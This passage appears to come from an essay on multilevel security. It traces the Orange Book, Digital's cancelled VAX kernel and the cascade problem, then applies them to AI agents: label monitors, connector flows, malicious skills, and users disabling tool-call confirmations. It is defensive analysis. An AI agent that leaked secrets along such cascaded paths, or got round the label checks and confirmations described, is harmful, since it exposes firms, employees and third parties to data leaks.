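A vendor could earn one of the highest certificates for a computer and still find hardly any buyers. According to *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015), US evaluators completed 76 Orange Book evaluations between 1984 and 1998, some for new versions of the same product, and only 15 were at class B2 or above. The evaluators had called B1 "training wheels" because they expected companies to build a simple labelled system first and then move up to higher classes. By 1990 it was clear that commercial customers didn't need the Bell-LaPadula rules and wouldn't use them. The government fell back on promoting C2, a class without labels, under the slogan "C2 by '92".

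### The VAX security kernel

In 1981 Digital Equipment Corporation, then a leading computer maker, began planning a security kernel for its VAX computers, aiming for A1, the highest class. The kernel divided one machine into several virtual machines, each running an ordinary operating system at its own security level, so customers could keep much of their existing software. A prototype worked by 1984. The finished kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements, and the formal specification, which Digital never completed, would have run to over 12,000 lines. Full trials outside the company began in late 1989 and went very well. The developers were confident that the kernel could earn its A1 rating.

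Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990, before selling any copies. Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, had concluded that Digital would lose less by cancelling it than by supporting an unprofitable product. The VAX model it ran on was by then slow and expensive compared with newer ones. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the standard office network, and potential customers complained. Many of them had also moved from shared computers to workstations. Digital knew how to fix these problems but didn't expect sales to cover the cost. US export controls on B3 and A1 operating systems would have made it hard to sell the kernel even to NATO allies.

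The sales of similar products suggest that Lipner was right that there were too few buyers, though some of his colleagues disagreed. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original SCOMP, the first system to reach A1, and never broke even on it. When the company planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3, so Honeywell dropped the formal proofs. Another A1 project, LOCK, survived by narrowing over seven years into a guard for military mail, as Smith (2001) describes in *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System*.

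Slow evaluation and small sales made each other worse. Work on Blacker, a set of network encryption devices, began in 1984, but it didn't receive its A1 rating until 1991, after five years of evaluation. By the time such a product reached the market, ordinary products had overtaken it in everything except security. Government buyers often asked for strong security and then waived the requirement, which left secure products with fewer customers and higher prices.

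### Trouble in daily use

Users had a real need for multilevel systems. Ross Anderson (2020), in *Multilevel security*, describes how Paul Karger, who worked for the US Air Force in the 1960s, had to log off from a Confidential computer, walk across a yard to another hut, show a pass to an armed guard and log on to a Secret computer more than a dozen times a day. A multilevel computer would have saved him the walk, but such computers brought new difficulties.

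Developers had to rewrite or heavily modify many applications, because ordinary programs aren't written to handle losing access to a file mid-task when a label rises. Anderson's 2008 edition of *Multilevel Security* gives the example of a licence server, which checks that an office isn't running more copies of a program than it has paid for. When a High user starts the program, the request to the server is High, so the operating system relabels the server High and Low users can no longer reach it. The office could break the licence terms by running a second server, find a server built for several levels, or use the program at only one level.

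Shared components such as databases and window systems had the same problem on a larger scale. They collected so many labels that nobody was cleared to use them, so builders exempted them and added them to the trusted computing base. Each exemption solved an immediate problem, but together they made the base larger, more expensive to evaluate and harder to trust.

Over-classification was just as persistent, because labels rose automatically but lowering one required someone to take responsibility for the decision. British systems made this worse by returning "classified" when a Low user tried to see or change a High record. In practice, most people then needed the highest clearance to do their jobs.

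The closest precedent for the office assistant is the Naval Research Laboratory's Military Message Experiment, a trial of military email. Lipner reports that the trial showed a system based on the Bell-LaPadula model to be almost unusable for this work and hard to use securely. A US Air Force survey also found that many sites had installed multilevel systems but did not use their multilevel features.

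When a secure system is too awkward, people go around it, so security can fail without any flaw in the equipment. The American diplomat Kurt Volker texted from a personal phone because the password on his government phone kept failing. During the coronavirus crisis, British ministers held cabinet meetings on Zoom because they weren't allowed to take the government's encrypted terminals home. A junior official at the British tax office copied the personal details of all the nation's children and their families onto two CDs, which then got lost in the post. The official didn't know that such data needed more care, partly because only senior officials could read the full classification manual.

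### Running everything at the highest level

As computers became cheaper, most government offices settled for a separate network for each level. Each network runs at "system high", which means everyone on it must have clearance for its most secret data, and anything that leaves it counts as equally secret until someone reviews it. Staff switch one keyboard and screen between networks. Anderson reports that the multilevel systems still in use are mostly the guards that connect these networks.

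The arrangement over-classifies by design. A canteen menu written on a Secret network needs a release decision before it can go to an uncleared cook. The arrangement also offers little protection within a level. Before the September 2001 attacks, US intelligence agencies had split their information into over a million compartments and failed to piece together what they knew. They then relaxed many of the rules so that staff could share more, and Anderson regards Edward Snowden's disclosures as a downside of that change.

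Sometimes the best solution was to take the secret data off the computers. Britain's Royal Air Force spent ten years and £500 million on a system to manage stores at 80 bases. The system had one database for goods such as jet fuel and another for Secret items such as nuclear bombs, with a one-way device between them. After the Cold War the classification rules eased, and almost all the remaining Secret data turned out to be material that never changed, such as manuals, so the air force put it on a CD and locked it in a safe. Similarly, if someone at the manufacturing firm copied each delivery date from the board memo into the order system when the board approved it, the assistant would have no reason to open the memo.

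### The cascade problem

Connecting separate systems creates a different risk. Under the 1985 risk index, a B3 system could hold Unclassified, Confidential and Secret data together, or Confidential, Secret and Top Secret data. Suppose an organisation has one B3 system of each kind and joins them with a link that carries only Secret data, which both may hold.

| System | Levels | Risk index | Class required |
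|---|---|---|---|
| First | Unclassified to Secret | 3 − 0 = 3 | B3 |
| Second | Confidential to Top Secret | 5 − 2 = 3 | B3 |
| Both, with the link | Unclassified to Top Secret | 5 − 0 = 5 | beyond 1985 technology |

An attacker who defeats the second system can relabel a Top Secret file as Secret. The link, which is allowed to carry Secret files, then sends it to the first system. If the attacker defeats that system too, an uncleared user can read the file. Each approval was correct, but nobody approved the path from Top Secret to Unclassified. Defeating both systems is harder than defeating one, unless they have the same flaw.

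Millen and Schwartz (1988) proved in *The cascading problem for interconnected networks* that this cannot happen if, for every pair of systems, either the two have no level in common or one system's range lies inside the other's. Any group of connected systems then includes one that already has approval for the group's full range. The two systems in the table don't meet this condition because their ranges overlap but neither contains the other.

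Firms that approve agents one at a time can easily build a cascade. Suppose the manufacturing firm lets its board agent read board papers and write to the managers' planning notes, reasoning that a mistake would only reach managers. Later it lets its supplier agent read the planning notes and write to suppliers, on the assumption that the notes contain nothing from the board. If the board agent carelessly mentions the plan to replace the supplier in a summary, and the supplier agent carelessly repeats it in a reply, the supplier learns of the plan. If each agent let such a secret through once in 100 times and their errors were independent, both would do so once in 10,000 times. But two agents built on the same model are likely to misjudge the same sentence, so the rate could be close to one in 100.

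Connectors, which link an agent to outside services such as a mailbox or file store, are a worse case if they all feed one context. An agent with s sources and d destinations has s × d possible flows, with no barrier between them. Six sources and five destinations need 11 approvals but open 30 flows, and one more destination opens another six. Someone who approves a calendar connector is probably thinking about the calendar and not the six new ways for data to leave. Before each approval, ordinary code could list every path the new connection would complete, with the most secret source and the least trusted reader on each. The firm would then approve those paths as well as the connector.

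### Why users loosen an agent's limits

Users of agents have the same reasons to prefer convenience as buyers did in the 1980s. OpenClaw, one of the self-hosted agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, needs passwords, local files and access to accounts to act for its user. It appeared in November 2025, and by May 2026 it had more than 360,000 stars on GitHub, where only five projects had more. By then researchers had also recorded over 100 vulnerabilities in it, 46 of critical or high severity, and had found hundreds of malicious skills that users could install. Although stars measure interest rather than use, the known flaws evidently didn't deter many people.

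Pirch and colleagues find that developers of general-purpose agents often add security in ways that keep the product easy to use, without enforcing a strict security model. Products designed primarily for security usually have fewer features. Wrappers such as NemoClaw fall in between, running an existing agent inside a restricted environment to keep its features. Running any of these agents securely takes detailed knowledge and careful configuration, so many owners will probably leave the protective features unused, as the Air Force sites did.

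Some users turn off protections, such as the confirmation of tool calls that would have stopped the Cursor attack. This is understandable, because they notice every interruption but never see the leaks that confirmation prevents. Strict label checks are even harder to tolerate, because they almost halved the number of tasks completed in Girrens and Wang's tests.

Exemptions are also multiplying again. SEAgent's developers, for example, suggested a trusted label for the Wikipedia tool. Files may also be over-classified, because Copilot now labels the files it generates by the same rule that pushed files on military workstations to the top level. If many harmless summaries are marked "Highly Confidential", employees will learn to lower labels without much thought.

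### What is easier for agents

An office can label its files without classifying them from scratch, because most companies already record who may open each document. A monitor can use that list as the label's set of permitted readers and update it when the sharing settings change. But sharing settings are often too generous, as employees with Copilot have found. A label taken from a badly protected folder would let the agent send the folder's contents to everyone who can open it, so the firm would have to correct the settings of its most sensitive folders first.

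Restructuring also takes much less work than it did for Digital or for military offices. A developer can give an agent a second context, a narrower tool or a separate memory by changing the program around the model, and can undo the change if it interferes with the work. Better design can also recover some of the lost usefulness, as Prudentia did by giving its planner the security rules. Developers of military systems could seldom try several designs on real users and keep the best.

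Finally, a firm can accept some leaks if they cost less than preventing them. Suppose each of the assistant's 12,500 messages a year saves the firm $2. Strict checks that blocked a third of them would cost about $8,300 a year, which is probably more than the firm would lose from an occasional stray remark about a delivery. If the checks applied only to the 250 replies that draw on board papers, blocking a third would cost about $170, and preventing a single leak of the board's plans could save many times that.

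The British defence software Purple Penelope was similarly tolerant. It raised the label on a user's work as the user opened more sensitive files, but let the user choose any label for the result. To lower a label, the user had to confirm the release in a window that malicious software couldn't control, and the system logged the decision. One of its designers told Anderson that they couldn't stop a determined leaker and only wanted to "make sure we arrest the right person". A manager could confirm the assistant's releases in the same way, and would do so about once a working day if only replies based on board papers needed confirmation. A hostile program could still hide a secret in a document that the user meant to release.

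The firm can justify risking leaks to save time only when the secrets are its own. If the assistant leaks an employee's salary or another company's designs, most of the harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk and gain nothing from the time saved.
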